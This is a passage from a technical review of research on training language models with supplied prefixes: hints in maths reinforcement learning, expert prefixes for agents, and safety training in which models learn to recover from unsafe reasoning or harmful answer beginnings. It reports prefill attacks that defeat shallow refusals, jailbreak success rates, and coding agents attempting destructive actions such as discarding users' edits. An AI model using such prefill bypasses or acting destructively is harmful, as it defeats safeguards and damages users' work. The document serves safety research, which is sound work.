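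The factor also changed the hints. For a geometry problem about a moving intersection point, HiLL wrote an 18-word hint that suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. Without the factor, the hint was 108 words long, defined the coordinates and specified which equations to write. The model succeeded in 13% of attempts with the short hint and 38% with the long one. The short hint leaves more of the problem for the model to practice, which could explain the better results even if reliance itself played no role. An experiment that compared hints of equal length and difficulty but different reliance would separate the two explanations.

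Reliance also depends on wording unrelated to the mathematics. When the prompt introduced the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you", the model tended to begin with "Given the hint", which it would be unlikely to write without one. HiLL therefore appends the hint without an introduction. POPE's instruction to continue without restating the guidance probably raised reliance in a similar way, and it weakened transfer.

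### Higher training reward without better test results

A model that has learned to exploit hints earns more reward in training without doing better once the hints are removed. *ADHint* (2025) reports this for GHPO, a method that gives the model a fixed share of the solution, such as 25% or 50%, on the hardest problems. With heavy hinting, the model's training reward was high, but its benchmark scores did not improve to match. The updates were also large and unstable. *ADHint* suggests that the model was adapting to an unfamiliar style of reasoning instead of learning the content of the hints.

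*QuestA* (2025) is a counterexample to *ADHint*'s conclusion that training with a fixed share of the solution always generalizes poorly. *QuestA* trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same problems with and without a preset part of the solution. On tests without hints, the model's average score rose from 53.1% to 60.4% with ordinary training, or to 63.3% with partial solutions. The partial solutions therefore contributed about 3 of the 10 points gained. A study that compared a hinted model only with its starting point would attribute the whole gain to the hints.

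Restoring the learning signal doesn't ensure that a model will do better once the prefix is removed. In *Learning from Unreachable Rewards*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend products, each identified by a four-token code. When the model couldn't produce the right code, they supplied the shortest prefix that made it reachable. On a set of musical-instrument purchases, this reduced the share of groups with no learning signal from about 63% to 17%. Tested without a prefix, the model ranked the right product in its top ten 11.8% of the time, the same as after ordinary reinforcement learning. It ranked the right product in its top fifty 19.9% of the time, compared with 16.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

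One can also test for dependence by measuring how much the hints help before and after training. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowRL*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model short statements of relevant mathematical facts in place of partial solutions. They report accuracy in percent in both conditions:

| | Without hints | With hints | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems, before training | 22.4 | 33.5 | 11.1 |
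| Training problems, after training | 64.3 | 77.0 | 12.7 |
| Benchmarks, before training | 60.5 | 63.6 | 3.2 |
| Benchmarks, after training | 70.1 | 74.2 | 4.1 |

The differences grew only slightly while accuracy without hints rose a lot, so the model was not much more dependent on hints than before. However, hints may have contributed little to the improvement. JustRL, a model of the same size trained with a simple reinforcement-learning recipe, scored 68.6% on the same benchmarks without hints, within 1.5 points of KnowRL.

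### Shortening the prefix

Setlur and colleagues found that transfer to the original problems was slow when every prefix was long. But a short prefix may leave out the decisive step. Like Setlur and colleagues, Yu and colleagues saw accuracy jump as the prefix got longer. For most of the problems they examined, the jump came when the prefix first included one key part of the solution, and lengthening the prefix made little difference before or after that point. So no fixed percentage of the solution will suit every problem.

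Starting with long prefixes and shortening them in stages can fail at each change of stage. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped sharply whenever training moved to an earlier start. The researchers suspected that the model had overfitted to the easy patterns of the previous stage. Their final method, *R3*, mixes starts from all stages throughout training. Across eight reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 4.1 points higher on average with R3 than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The staged version was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

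Another solution is to adjust the prefix separately for each problem. Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, call their version *AdaBack*. It keeps a range of possible prefix lengths for every problem, initially from 0% to 100% of the solution, and draws a length at random from the range:

1. If the model's average reward is below a threshold, the drawn length becomes the new minimum, so the next prefix is longer.
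2. If the reward reaches the threshold, the drawn length becomes the new maximum and the minimum returns to zero, so the next prefix is shorter.
3. Occasionally, the program sets the length to zero regardless of the range, so that training includes the condition the model will face in testing.

Amani and colleagues tested AdaBack on an artificial task much like the corridor of doors. The model reads 16 bits and writes 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair can be 0 or 1. The second must be 1 if the matching input bit, the pair's first bit and the previous pair's second bit include an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Random guessing has a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all 16 pairs right.

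A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 1,024 examples learned the task in under 700 training steps with AdaBack. R3 reached an average reward of only 0.8 out of 1 after more than 16,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning stayed at 0.1, the reward for an answer in the right format. Adapting the prefix clearly helps when every step of a task is necessary and equally hard. AdaBack also improved base models' results in mathematics, but neither it nor ordinary reinforcement learning helped models that had already been trained to follow instructions or had seen most of the problem types.

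### A closing gap that is hard to interpret

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the prefix on a fixed schedule. For the first 50 training steps, the model receives the full reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The share it receives then falls smoothly to 10% by the end of training. Each group of attempts also includes some that start from the question alone. If the model fails to finish a prefix correctly, MOER replaces its attempt with DeepSeek-R1's complete answer. Unlike PrefixRL, MOER doesn't mask the prefix, so the model also learns to imitate it.

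During training, the model was always more accurate with a prefix than without one, but the gap steadily closed. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was internalizing what the prefix provided. But the prefix was also shrinking, and a 10% prefix would probably help less than a 90% prefix even if the model had learned nothing. To show internalization, they would need to measure the gap at a fixed prefix length throughout training. KnowRL's results allow a similar comparison for its hints.

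The final scores are better evidence. Without a prefix, MOER averaged 49.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 45.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.6% for the same training objective with complete expert answers throughout. The prefixes and their gradual withdrawal therefore added only about half a point to the gain from imitating complete answers. On three tests outside mathematics, the corresponding scores were 59.0%, 57.3% and 58.3%.

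Replacing failed attempts was more important. Without it, the mathematics average fell to 46.2% and training eventually collapsed. Two earlier prefix methods, Prefix-RFT (44.3%) and TRAPO (2.0%), also did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning in this comparison. Zhong and colleagues blame TRAPO's collapse on too much expert text, since up to four of the eight answers in a group could contain it. Both methods train on some of the supplied tokens, so their failures don't show that a masked prefix would cause the same instability.

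MOER also treats the model's continuation of a prefix as off-policy, even though the current model wrote it. The model gave these tokens lower probabilities than those it wrote from the bare question, as expected in unfamiliar states. Treating the continuations as on-policy instead made answers excessively long late in training, although the final average was almost the same, at 48.9%.

### Expert prefixes for agents

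Agent tasks can differ widely in length, so a single prefix length suits them even less well. *Agent-G2* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and in an online-shopping environment. The program carries out the first part of an expert's actions in the environment, and the model continues from the resulting state.

The learning signal is strongest when the model succeeds about half the time, so Wang and colleagues counted a prefix length as useful if the model succeeded in 40% to 60% of attempts with it. For most tasks, several neighboring lengths were useful. Three fixed schedules for shortening the prefix produced a useful length only 15% to 23% of the time, usually because the prefix was too long.

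Agent-G2 instead draws each task's prefix length from a normal distribution. The mean rises when the model has been failing on tasks of similar length, and the spread widens when its success varies a lot among them. The table gives ALFWorld success rates, in percent, for tests run from the true start.

| How training chose the prefix length | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix (GRPO) | 72.8 | 77.6 |
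| Linear decay | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Cosine decay | 83.6 | 89.4 |
| Decay in steps | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| One length for all tasks, adjusted to the success rate | 93.8 | 92.9 |
| Trying every length for each task | 86.0 | 96.1 |
| Agent-G2 | 95.3 | 98.4 |

Every method in the table that used prefixes beat training without them. For the larger model, the three methods that set prefix length by the model's success also beat the three that followed a timetable. BEACON, the best method without expert prefixes, scored 91.4%, close to Agent-G2's 94.5%. In the shopping environment, Agent-G2 raised the rate of successful purchases from 56.8% to 78.9% for the smaller model and from 66.1% to 84.4% for the larger one. Trying every length reached 89.8% for the larger model, but in ALFWorld that method took almost five times as long per training step.

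By step 200, most of Agent-G2's prefixes were close to zero length, so the model practiced from the true start late in training, as in the backward methods for games. Its scores therefore don't isolate backward transfer. Agent-G2 also trains the model to imitate the expert's actions in the prefix. Removing this imitation training lowered the smaller model's success rate to 86.7%, so direct training on the early actions produced some of the gain. Imitating the prefixes was far from enough by itself, though, since a model trained only on them succeeded 26.6% of the time.

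The benefit of random variation is less clear. Using the average length every time lowered success to 89.8%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer coverage of the useful lengths. But drawing lengths evenly from a range around the average gave 88.3%, slightly worse than no variation.

### Prefixes from weaker models

A prefix can help even if it is incorrect. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to continue solutions begun by much smaller models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 200 prefixes from each source and judged that most of those from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B were misleading or gave no useful guidance. Prefixes from Qwen models were usually better.

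The table gives averages on six mathematics tests in percent, without prefixes.

| Source of prefixes | Share of training with a prefix | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 27.8 | 72.2 |
| None (GRPO) | 0% | 38.3 | 67.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 39.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50% | 39.2 | 67.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 38.6 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20% | 38.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 38.9 | 67.2 |
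| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 38.1 | 68.8 |

Ordinary training made the model more reliable but narrowed the set of problems it could solve. Adding a small share of Gemma prefixes recovered about two-thirds of that loss, with little change in pass@1. Shen and colleagues argue that unfamiliar text keeps the model from settling too early on its preferred approach, while text by a related model is too similar to do this. The model was indeed less certain about its next words after a Gemma prefix than after one of its own.

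This explanation fits most of the table, but the differences are small and the table doesn't show how much they vary between runs. The explanation also concerns the variety of solutions, while an expert prefix helps mainly by making a hard problem solvable. A misleading beginning would be much less useful for a problem the model can barely solve even with good guidance.

Errors in a prefix may do limited damage because the reward depends on the final answer. A model that follows a wrong hint to a wrong answer earns no reward, so training doesn't reinforce that attempt. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) gives this explanation for why performance declined only gradually when hints contained deliberate errors. It also credits the gradual withdrawal of hints, which forces the model to find solutions that work without them.

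### How much training should start from the bare question?

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, using a prefix in 20% of training gave the best pass@128, and using one in 50% gave the best pass@1. The advantage at 50% was only 0.2 points, so the experiment supports including some prefixes but doesn't identify an ideal share.

The model that always trained with a prefix is more informative about transfer because it never practiced from the bare question. Its success rate there still rose from 27.8% to 38.6%, about as much as with ordinary training. This is backward transfer by the definition used in PrefixRL's experiment. But many of the Gemma prefixes made no real progress on the problem, so the model still had to do nearly all the work the test requires. A model trained with long expert prefixes gets much less of that practice.

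The share of natural starts can also rise without a set schedule. HiLL and the self-hinting method give hints only when every attempt at a problem fails or every attempt earns the same reward, so more problems return to their original form as the model improves. The hardest problems may still keep their hints until the end of training. A good average score doesn't show that the model has learned to solve those problems unaided, so they need a separate test without hints.

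## Does training on unsafe prefixes make a model's own behavior safer?

Training on unsafe prefixes usually makes a model's own answers safer, including in tests where the model writes the whole answer itself. But most experiments check only the final answer, so they don't show whether the model begins unsafe answers less often or just recovers from them more often. Unlike a partial solution in mathematics, an unsafe prefix leads the model away from a good answer, and the model earns its reward by changing course.

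### Safety training that stops after a few tokens

Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests nearly always open their refusals the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

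To see whether it does, the researchers compared safety-trained models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a whole harmful answer is a product:

P(answer | request) = P(first token | request) · P(rest of answer | request and first token)

Training can make this product tiny by shrinking the first factor while leaving the second unchanged. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

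Qi and colleagues attribute this to the states that training covers. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores what the model writes, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has almost no effect on what it would do there.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose another cause in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that later tokens produce weaker updates because they influence less of the text than early tokens do. They found that the difference between a safety-trained model and a base model fades with position, but both explanations predict that. Training on a small set of new examples worked and changed the later positions considerably, which suggests that missing training states are a large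 part of the problem.

### Answers that begin harmfully and turn back

Qi and colleagues built these examples from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse immediately. The other half, it received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to continue with the refusal. The loss covered only the refusal. To preserve the model's other abilities, they gave four times as much weight to ordinary requests paired with the model's own earlier answers.

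After this fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. On the same requests, the success rates of two kinds of attack in which the model wrote its whole answer itself also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. This looks like forward transfer from injected states to natural ones, but half of the safety training was plain refusals, which may have produced some of the gain.

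In later tests, the protection weakened as the harmful beginning got longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Gemma model with this kind of training refused to continue harmful beginnings of 500 tokens between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The model without the training almost never refused. The test looked for standard refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so it would miss refusals that came later or used other wording.

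The same researchers trained a simple classifier to detect harmful text from a model's internal activity, and it remained nearly perfect even after 2,500 harmful tokens. The model evidently still had the information it needed to recognize the harm, but that information did not lead it to stop.

The original remedy worked well on shorter prefixes when Bach and colleagues retested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It reduced harmful continuations from 23.0% to 0.8%, almost as low as the 0.5% they achieved with their own method.

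### RECAP: recovering from another model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more chances to go wrong and to recover. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, first measured how much the start of the reasoning affects the answer. They took the first 200 words of reasoning by a small model with weak safety training and had four larger models from the same family continue from there. On average, the larger models' share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 58% to 37%.

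Their method, *RECAP*, uses such beginnings in reinforcement learning:

1. For each harmful request, a 7-billion-parameter model with weak safety training writes five pieces of reasoning. The program keeps one that a classifier judges unsafe or, if there is none, the one that the classifier considers least likely to be safe.
2. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, a version of the same model that refuses too often writes reasoning that leads toward a refusal.
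3. For half of the requests of both kinds, the first 500 words of this reasoning become the beginning of the trained model's own reasoning. The other half start normally.
4. The model makes 16 attempts at each request, and the reward depends only on the final answer.
5. The update masks the supplied words.

The training set had 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones that models tend to refuse, and 3,000 math problems, which never had a prefix. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the same prompts without prefixes, using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests.

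| Model and test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, direct requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| 8B, direct requests with unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| 8B, Fortress | 60.8 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| 14B, direct requests | 68.7 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 14B, direct requests with unsafe reasoning supplied | 49.2 | 80.5 | 98.1 |
| 14B, WildJailbreak | 34.4 | 77.6 | 91.7 |
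| 14B, Fortress | 57.9 | 67.9 | 80.2 |

Peng and colleagues report average gains over DAPO of 12.3% on direct requests and 21.0% on jailbreak prompts. Both are relative increases, not percentage points. The 12.3% figure also includes tests with supplied reasoning, which account for nearly all of the gain. On direct requests without a prefix, DAPO had already reached 97% and 99%, leaving little room for improvement.

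The jailbreak results are much better evidence of transfer because these tests supplied no reasoning for the models to continue, and RECAP still raised the share of safe answers by an average of 15 percentage points. The models also kept answering harmless requests. On one test of such requests, the 8B model gave helpful answers 78.0% of the time with DAPO and 91.9% with RECAP, while the 14B model's rate was 96.8% with both. Human judges also found a safety gain in a sample of 250 answers, rating 82.0% of DAPO's answers and 92.8% of RECAP's as safe.

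Prefixes from an unrelated model worked almost as well. A Qwen model trained with reasoning prefixes from a small Llama model gave safe answers to 89.9% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 90.7% when the prefixes came from the Qwen-based generator and 80.7% with DAPO.

### How many prefixes, how long and from where?

In further experiments on the 8B model, Peng and colleagues used only the 2,000 safety-related prompts and added prefixes only to the harmful ones, varying the share with prefixes from 25% to 100%. As the share increased, safety first rose and then fell. Larger shares also made the model less helpful on harmless requests. The researchers settled on 50%.

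When every harmful request in training came with an unsafe prefix, the model never practiced answering one from the beginning. It was still safer than the DAPO model on jailbreak prompts without a prefix, which counts as backward transfer under the definition used for the mathematics experiments. But it did worse than models trained on a mixture of harmful requests with and without prefixes, and the researchers conclude that it had not learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. It may have been safer than the DAPO model mainly because it more often corrected itself after it began reasoning unsafely.

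Safety generally improved as prefixes grew from 100 to 500 words and declined at 700, although every length beat DAPO. A longer unsafe prefix gives the model a harder recovery to practice, but the researchers suspect that at 700 words the model relied too much on the supplied text.

The prefixes also had to contain flawed reasoning. A model trained on prefixes with safe reasoning about the same harmful requests did significantly worse than one trained without prefixes. In mathematics, by contrast, correct prefixes help. Refusing is easy once the reasoning already points toward a refusal, so the model can earn the reward without learning to produce that reasoning itself.

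RECAP also changed how the models reasoned without a prefix. On WildJailbreak, the RECAP-trained model reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of responses, compared with 43.9% for DAPO. When the model continued from supplied unsafe reasoning, 69% of its first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of its continuation, so it was not just reacting to the point where the supplied text ended.

### Self-ReSET: recovering from the model's own reasoning

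Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that fixed prefixes can't cover the mistakes a model will make itself, especially as those mistakes change during training. Their method uses replayed states:

1. The model answers ordinary training prompts from the beginning.
2. A *guard model*, a separate classifier, labels the text at every token of the reasoning. If it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or questionable, the program treats the reasoning as unsafe.
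3. The program cuts the reasoning at the first such token and saves the prompt and the text up to that point.
4. The saved prefixes go into a buffer that holds 256 of them. When it is full, each new prefix replaces the oldest.
5. Training starts from the buffer whenever it contains anything, and from ordinary prompts only when it is empty. The model writes 16 continuations of each prefix and earns a reward of 1 for a safe answer or, if the request was harmless, for a safe answer that isn't a refusal.

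As the model produces less unsafe reasoning, the buffer empties sooner, so a larger share of attempts automatically starts from the true beginning instead of from a saved prefix. Continuations of saved prefixes never go back into the buffer, which keeps errors from compounding.

The guard model determines which mistakes the trained model practices on. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, GPT-4o agreed with 94% of the guard's unsafe flags, but the guard missed about a third of the pieces GPT-4o judged unsafe. The buffer therefore contains few false alarms but may leave out whole types of unsafe reasoning.

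The researchers trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests and compared Self-ReSET with DAPO and their own version of RECAP. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers on four sets of jailbreak prompts without prefixes.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.1 | 74.9 | 78.3 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 49.0 | 86.3 | 91.1 | 94.4 |
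| Qwen3-8B | 54.9 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 91.9 |

Self-ReSET did best with all three models, and it did not make them noticeably less helpful on harmless requests or worse at mathematics. The researchers also had the models continue unsafe reasoning that the models had produced themselves. The next table shows how often the final answer was safe. The first number in each cell is for continuing from the first 50 tokens of that reasoning, and the second is for continuing from all of it.

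| Model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.3 → 11.5 | 38.9 → 14.5 | 74.8 → 39.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.8 → 22.0 | 72.4 → 40.7 | 82.1 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 → 40.6 | 60.4 → 40.6 | 87.7 → 81.1 |

Zhang and colleagues call Self-ReSET's recovery stable at different depths, which is fair for Qwen3-8B, but the Qwen-7B model's success rate fell by almost half.

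### Does it matter who wrote the prefix?

The comparison is not direct evidence that replayed states are better than injected ones, because Zhang and colleagues' version of RECAP differs from Self-ReSET in several other ways. It always cuts the reasoning after 500 words, while Self-ReSET cuts where the guard model first detects a problem. It uses prefixes for a fixed half of the prompts, while Self-ReSET concentrates on prompts where the model has recently gone wrong. It also trained for six passes over the data and Self-ReSET for only three, so extra passes don't explain Self-ReSET's advantage.

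This version may also be weaker than the original, whose code was not yet public. Zhang and colleagues don't mention generating several candidates and keeping an unsafe one, as Peng and colleagues did. Without that step, some prefixes may have contained safe reasoning, which made training worse in the original experiments. The new version also used a reward of 0 or 1, while the original used a continuous safety score that worked better. In the original experiments, RECAP beat DAPO on WildJailbreak by 16 points with the Llama-8B model, compared with 5 points in the new version, but the training prompts and judges also differed.

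The unsafe prefixes for RECAP came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is also one of the three trained models, so for that model the prefixes were the starting policy's own text. The gap between RECAP and Self-ReSET was largest for that model, at 12 points, compared with 3 points for the Llama model. If unfamiliar text were RECAP's main weakness, the gap should have been smallest there.

This result suggests that authorship alone doesn't explain Self-ReSET's advantage. The prefixes may have to come from a recent version of the model, or the cutting point and the choice of prompts may matter more. An experiment could separate these possibilities by using the same guard model, cutting rule and share of prefixes for both kinds of text.

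### Entering less often or recovering more often?

Safe final answers can come from two different improvements. Let e be the *entry rate*, the probability that the model begins unsafe reasoning on a harmful request, and let r be the *recovery rate*, the probability that it then still gives a safe answer. If unsafe answers come only after unsafe reasoning, then

share of unsafe answers = e · (1 − r)

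Suppose e is 10% and r is 20%, so 8% of answers are unsafe. Raising r to 80% reduces this to 2% if e stays the same. But if e also rises to 40%, the share of unsafe answers is back at 8%.

Recovery training might raise the entry rate, because a masked update does not directly make the unsafe beginning less likely. Attempts from the true start discourage entry, but only as long as entry tends to end badly. Suppose a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0. A model that avoids unsafe reasoning earns 1, and a model that enters it earns r on average, so entry lowers the expected reward by 1 − r. With a recovery rate of 20%, the difference is 0.8. At 99%, it is 0.01, and training barely discourages entry. This doesn't reward the model for entering, but other influences could then push the entry rate up. A bonus for corrections, like the one in SCoRe, could make entry earn more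 than avoidance if it were large enough.

The formal results don't settle the question. An optimal policy would not need to visit unsafe reasoning, so training there doesn't improve Kakade and Langford's bound. PrefixRL's theorem doesn't apply either, because it assumes that every prefix comes from a successful solution. The case for recovery training is closer to the reasoning behind DAgger, that the model will sometimes make mistakes and so should practice what to do after them.

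Neither RECAP nor Self-ReSET reports an entry rate. Zhang and colleagues measure the recovery rate when the model reasons without a prefix, and it is substantially higher for Self-ReSET than for the other reinforcement-learning methods. But they calculate it only over the attempts in which the guard model found unsafe reasoning. The recovery rate can therefore rise because the trained model's unsafe reasoning is milder than before, even if the model is no better at recovering from the serious forms.

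Final safety scores partly limit the possible answers. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave unsafe answers to 51.9% of the WildJailbreak prompts, so by the formula it must have entered unsafe reasoning at least that often. After Self-ReSET, 8.7% of its answers were unsafe. The entry rate would then be about 17% if the recovery rate was 50%, and about 44% if the recovery rate was 80%. The entry rate could have risen only if the recovery rate exceeded 83%. These estimates are rough because the guard model misses some unsafe reasoning and a different model judged the answers.

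In the published example of Self-ReSET's success, the model first calls the request concerning, then begins to justify helping, and finally recognizes the problem and refuses. A measure of final safety scores this the same as a direct refusal. But the unsafe reasoning may itself do harm if the user can read it or the model has already acted on it, so it also matters whether the model starts reasoning this way at all.

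Some evidence suggests that a model can practice recovering from mistakes without learning to make them. In the arithmetic experiments by Ye and colleagues, models trained on solutions with inserted and then retracted errors rarely made such errors themselves. Those errors were random, though, whereas an unsafe beginning is often the most direct way to comply with a request.

### Training on the model's own answers from the start

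Other methods discourage the model from starting an unsafe answer by training on every token of answers it writes from the beginning. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, *OPSA*, which uses on-policy distillation with two copies of the same model. The student sees only the request, while the teacher, which stays fixed, also sees an instruction to reason safely. If the student begins to comply with a harmful request, the update lowers the probability of doing so at the token where compliance starts.

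The method works only if the instruction changes the teacher's behavior. Fu and colleagues tested 30 instructions and chose the one that most often turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. In a separate experiment with three models and three instructions, a higher success rate by this measure always led to a safer student.

The table compares OPSA with *ThinkSafe*, which fine-tunes a model on safe answers that the same model wrote earlier under a safety instruction. Both methods used training prompts from the same dataset. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers on three tests without prefixes, then the percentage on a test that supplies a harmful beginning.

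| Model | No prefix: ThinkSafe | No prefix: OPSA | Harmful beginning: ThinkSafe | Harmful beginning: OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0 | 32.3 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 10.0 | 8.8 | 8.2 | 0.4 |

OPSA therefore improved recovery from injected states without training on any. This is probably because the models often complied with harmful requests before OPSA training, so many of the students' own answers early in training began unsafely. The teacher then supplied better next tokens from those states, which the students had reached themselves. A model that already refuses nearly everything would give the teacher fewer unsafe beginnings to correct.

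OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe with three of the five models against an attack that adapts over several rounds, and Qwen3-1.7B refused harmless requests more often with OPSA. OPSA also matches the teacher's full set of probabilities at each token, while ThinkSafe copies one chosen token. OPSA's gains may come partly from this richer signal and not only from training in the student's own states.

Fu and colleagues also provide indirect evidence about entry. In 500 harmful answers by the smallest Qwen model, the teacher and the untrained model differed most on the first ten tokens, where the model commits to helping or refusing. OPSA brought the model's probabilities for these tokens much closer to the teacher's than ThinkSafe did. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that the first few tokens largely determine the outcome, but closer probabilities don't directly measure a drop in entry.

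*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes *OPCT*, a similar method with a different source of guidance. For example, the student might see a question along with a wrong answer the user has added, while the teacher sees only the question. By matching the teacher, the student learns to behave as though the wrong answer were absent.

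Han and colleagues tested this on three model families for each problem. Before training, the models adopted the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time. Fine-tuning on fixed answers from the teacher reduced this to 11.2%, and OPCT reduced it to 8.1%. On jailbreak prompts from an attacker trained separately against each model, models trained with OPCT resisted almost 99% of the time. The abstract reports 87% as the resistance rate for fixed-answer training, but the introduction reports it as the attacker's success rate. Fixed-answer training also lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 28 points, while OPCT largely avoided such losses.

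No published experiment compares these methods directly with RECAP or Self-ReSET. Results for the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, allow only a rough comparison. On WildJailbreak, OPSA reduced the model's unsafe answers from 50.0% to 12.7%, and Self-ReSET reduced them from 51.2% to 5.4%. The training prompts and test samples differed, but these results are not evidence that training from the true start makes recovery practice unnecessary.

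### Events in the middle of an agent's task

An agent's mistakes can be harder to undo than a chatbot's because its actions change files and other systems. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, describes one way to reduce this risk. Codex models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as discarding someone's work, when they found edits the user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had another model play the user and make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them.

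The agent begins at the true start and reaches the moment of the edit by its own actions, so only the edit comes from outside and there is no prefix to mask. The edit also resembles something real users do, whereas RECAP's unsafe reasoning is text that the model would otherwise have had to write itself, so the agent is more likely to meet similar states in use.

OpenAI reported that the new model preserved users' changes better than earlier Codex models in a test. The models also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the inserted edits. But the training does directly reward the agent for leaving the edits alone, rather than for recovering after discarding them, because the agent may be unable to restore discarded work.

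## Does a model behave the same in an inserted history as in its own?

A model does not always behave the same in an inserted history as in its own. Some recent language models can recognize text inserted into their side of a conversation, and others return to their usual answer without recognizing the inserted text. When researchers resumed AI agents from records of real incidents, the original behavior recurred in 5.5% to 100% of replays, depending on the case.

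This matters for transfer because a model that can tell inserted histories from its own can learn a behavior in one without applying it in the other. In the example of the two identical-looking rooms, there was no clue to tell them apart, but text that looks inserted provides one. A model could use it to learn to turn back from unsafe reasoning that reads like another model's while still following unsafe reasoning that reads like its own.

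That is an inference from how training works, not an experimental result. RECAP is evidence against the extreme version, since its models became safer on prompts that supplied no reasoning. But they might have improved more if they had been unable to tell the supplied reasoning from their own.

Tests that start from inserted histories can mislead for the same reason. Suppose a model turns back from unsafe reasoning 95% of the time when it recognizes the reasoning as inserted, and 60% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 35% of inserted histories, the test will show a recovery rate of

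0.35 · 95% + 0.65 · 60% ≈ 72%

In histories the model wrote itself, the rate would be 60%.

### Past actions as evidence about who is acting

A model trained only to predict text bases its predictions on everything in a transcript, including what the actions reveal about whoever took them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) explains that when the model itself is acting, it can treat its own actions as evidence about its situation, an error the paper calls a delusion.

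For example, suppose 95% of the training transcripts come from careful programmers and 5% from reckless ones. A careful programmer deletes a failing test 1% of the time, and a reckless one does so 50% of the time. If the history contains one such deletion, the probability that the programmer is reckless becomes

(0.05 · 0.5) / (0.05 · 0.5 + 0.95 · 0.01) ≈ 72%

The predicted chance of another deletion rises from 3.5% to about 37%. This increase is correct if the model is predicting an unknown agent's transcript. If the model made the deletion itself, through an unlucky random choice, the deletion gives no new information about who is acting, and the probability should stay at 5%.

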